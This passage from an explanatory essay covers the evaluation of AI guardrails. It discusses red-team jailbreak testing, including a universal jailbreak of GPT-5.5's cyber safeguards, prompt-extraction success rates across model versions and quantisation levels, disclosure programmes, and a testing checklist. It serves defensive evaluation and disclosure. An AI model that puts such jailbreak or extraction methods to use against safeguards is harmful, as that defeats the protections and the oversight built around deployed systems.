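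Even simple comparisons need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between break rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each system. AISI has released a tool called optstop that avoids some of these runs, according to AISI's blog. It keeps running a test where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough, but it can't replace skilled attackers.

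The grading of answers can also be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attributes the reliance on model judges to the prohibitive cost of human grading, and tests such judges on 6,442 answers that people had checked. When the attacks, target models and topics were unfamiliar, as in a typical attack study, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. A team that uses model judges to save money can therefore end up with a large sample of nearly worthless labels. Human grading varies too. Researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had used crowd workers, students or colleagues, with no common standard for choosing them.

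### Access to scores and layers

Outsiders usually can't see inside a commercial system. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) lists as a limitation that the major platforms are closed, so it tests them as black boxes. Without internal access, a tester can't set two filters to the same false-positive rate or switch off one layer.

OpenAI gave UK AISI far more access when the institute tested safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The testers received prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off individual protections on request and turned off account bans. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave without passing through moderation,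 and testing the classifier alone would have missed them.

By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many moderation flags while searching. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably be banned before finding one. That is plausible, but quantifying it, as the safety case does, would require measuring how easily a banned attacker can open another account.

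This access came through a voluntary agreement. Other researchers can't demand the same conditions, so they can't repeat the tests.

### Systems that change, and models with several versions

In the spring of 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying the final version. The institute's result therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards.

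Attack success rates can differ greatly between versions of the same model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret key and attacked each version 1,000 times to extract it. The attacks extracted the key from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 4.63% of attempts and from the next version in 16.11%. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure.

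They also tested quantised models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory. For one release of CodeLlama 7B, the attack success rate was 18.21% at full precision and 69.52% at the lowest. The team suggests that heavily quantised models are more vulnerable, but the rate for one release of Llama 2 7B fell from 6.14% to 1.61%. Testers therefore can't correct for quantisation with a general rule and have to test the version they plan to use.

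A company may also sell one model in several forms. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, notes that systems built on the same model can carry different risks because each adds its own filters and data sources. OpenAI updated the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, to describe the safeguards for developers who use the API. It generally treated GPT-5.5's results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same model with more computing in parallel, and tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter. This saves effort but leaves the developer to judge what needs retesting.

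### Publishing attacks

To repeat an attack, other researchers need the prompts, the code and the exact settings, all of which also help criminals. *Jailbreak Foundry*, which rebuilt 30 published attacks, acknowledges that its software may make misuse easier for the same reason it makes results easier to check. Nasr and colleagues accept that people could misuse their automated attack, but argue that withholding it would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear robust.

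Their argument is strongest when someone can act on the result. A company can patch a service it runs, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. It also helps to report the result to the developer before publishing it. Transluce, an independent evaluator, does this for universal jailbreaks, which its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats as security vulnerabilities. The policy puts most other flaws in a model's behaviour in a separate category.

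### Reporting a jailbreak to its developer

Advance notice requires somewhere to send it. In August 2026, Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, described what they found at five companies:

| Company | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
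| Anthropic, for cyber misuse of Fable 5 | Unpaid programme open to anyone | No NDA; researchers agree a publication date with Anthropic and may tell other affected companies |
| OpenAI, for weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | An NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automated reply |
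| Meta | Vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks | – |

NDAs have a legitimate purpose, since publishing a jailbreak before the company fixes it could help attackers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper object to their length and breadth. An NDA with one company may prevent a researcher from warning other companies that the same jailbreak works on their models. Google objects to disclosure programmes for a different reason, because it considers jailbreaks a problem that takes long-term work across disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

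Researchers also lack clear legal protection. Testing for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules, and companies' promises not to pursue good-faith security researchers may not apply where their security programmes exclude jailbreaks. New laws may not provide protection either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a review by Disclose.io, found no legal safe harbour in any of ten US state bills for security research done with AI's help, which is somewhat different from attacking the AI itself. Companies have legal worries too, because a written record of a reported danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

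Gleave and Barton-Cooper ask companies for four changes:

- NDAs that let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected companies
- a public standard for grading severity, ideally with appeals to an independent expert
- reporting channels that stay open all year
- regular sharing of jailbreak data between companies.

Later, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and FLARE-AI, a tool released in July 2026, already sends AI reports into its process. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, would instead give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which could test a jailbreak on many companies' models and coordinate a government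 response. But the government would then both grade the jailbreak and decide on restrictions, so a company in Anthropic's position would still have no independent assessor.

### Who benefits from a weak test

Even with better reporting rules, developers would choose the same tests. A researcher who proposes a defence also picks the attacks to test it against and the rival defences to compare it with. A stronger attack takes more work and can only make the defence look worse. Companies have the same incentive. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the kind of comparison FAR.AI criticised. The overview reports safer answers to harmful requests and fewer needless refusals. Vendors have little commercial reason to pay for adaptive tests and ablations unless buyers ask for them.

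Flawed methods also get through peer review. Evertz and colleagues examined all 72 papers centred on language models that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common flaws in method, and every paper had at least one. In 53 papers, readers couldn't tell exactly which model had been used, and none of those papers discussed the problem. Thirty-four papers applied their findings to models they hadn't tested. Test data had leaked into training in 20 papers and probably had in another 27.

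Only about half of the 72 papers study the security of language models; the rest use the models for tasks such as finding software flaws. The audit shows that papers with basic gaps get through review, but not how often adaptive tests or ablations are missing, because it didn't count them. Narrower reviews give more direct evidence of these omissions. None of the 19 layered defences in the survey described earlier had a test with constant verdicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found no standardised, independent adaptive testing of defences that restrict an agent's actions. Its own preliminary test of one such defence was favourable, with an attack success rate below 5%, so outside testing can benefit defenders too.

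Inconsistent names for attacks make gaps in evaluations harder to spot. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) analysed 932 papers on attacks against language models and found the gradient attack GCG under 29 different names. Readers may have to compare the code to find out whether two defences faced the same attack. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges can make it impossible to compare defences fairly, though they grant that some of these limitations have practical reasons.

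### What money and access can't fix

With more money, evaluators could use larger samples, human graders and longer attacks. If they could see a guardrail's scores and turn its components off, they could compare guardrails at matched thresholds and run ablations. Publication rules could require all of this. Even then, a finite test could not prove that no attack exists.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. For the output filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, the upper bound on the break rate is 0.02%, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and needs only one that works. Testers also can't try attack techniques that nobody has invented yet.

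A learned classifier makes this worse, because it approximates the boundary between harmful and harmless text from examples. CNAS concludes that some exploitable errors will always remain, although good defences can make them very hard to find. By contrast, a developer can inspect the code of a fixed rule that lets an agent email only three addresses and prove that no prompt can get a message to a fourth. The proof covers only that rule and assumes that the rest of the system can't bypass it. There is no comparable proof for "gives no useful help with weapons", because nobody can define that exactly in code.

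### GovAI's recommendations

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a remedy for one field in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. It makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts.
2. Report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.
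3. Report on each major version of the product, since access tiers and platforms can have different safeguards.
4. Specify how requirements become stricter as the model gives more help with biology.
5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates.
6. Give vetted researchers special access as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever that access relaxes the model's restrictions.

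The first two recommendations would make selective comparisons harder, and the third directly addresses multiple deployments. If the GPT-5.5 case had concerned biology, the fifth would have required OpenAI to explain how it reassessed the model's safeguards after the update. But the recommendations mainly concern what developers report, so outsiders would still need access from developers and funding from someone else. Developers could also train on a shared benchmark. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations largely neglect access controls and monitoring after release, and it offers only a preliminary framework for including them.

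### Where a small team should start

A small team can't run a 5,000-hour campaign, but it can avoid the most misleading omissions. If the product is an agent, the team should first use ordinary code to block actions it couldn't undo, because that protection doesn't depend on detecting the attack. It can then test the guardrail in this order:

1. Write down what the guardrail must prevent and who is likely to try it.
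2. Send harmful requests to the model without the guardrail. If the model already refuses nearly all of them, the guardrail has little to add on those requests.
3. Send several hundred harmless requests from the actual product, and choose a threshold that blocks an acceptable number.
4. Try well-known jailbreaks, as in the *AI Security Leaderboard*, because attackers with little skill will probably try them first. The team should log the exact text the guardrail receives, since test code can supply the wrong one.
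5. Run a cheap alternative, such as a general model with a short prompt, at the same false-positive rate.
6. Give someone who knows how the guardrail works two days to break it, and record how long the first success takes.

The team should save the version, settings and date of every run, and repeat the tests after each update.

Even with good results, a team testing a guardrail should not claim that it is secure or stops a given percentage of real attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a low attack success rate with one set of prompts or one judge doesn't establish general robustness, and that a high rate under adaptive attack doesn't necessarily describe the risk from ordinary users. The team also can't claim to beat a product it didn't test, or credit the guardrail with refusals that the model would have produced anyway. The team could accurately report that none of 300 attempts with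 known jailbreaks succeeded on a named version, that the guardrail blocked four of 500 harmless requests, and that a colleague who knew the design broke it in nine hours.
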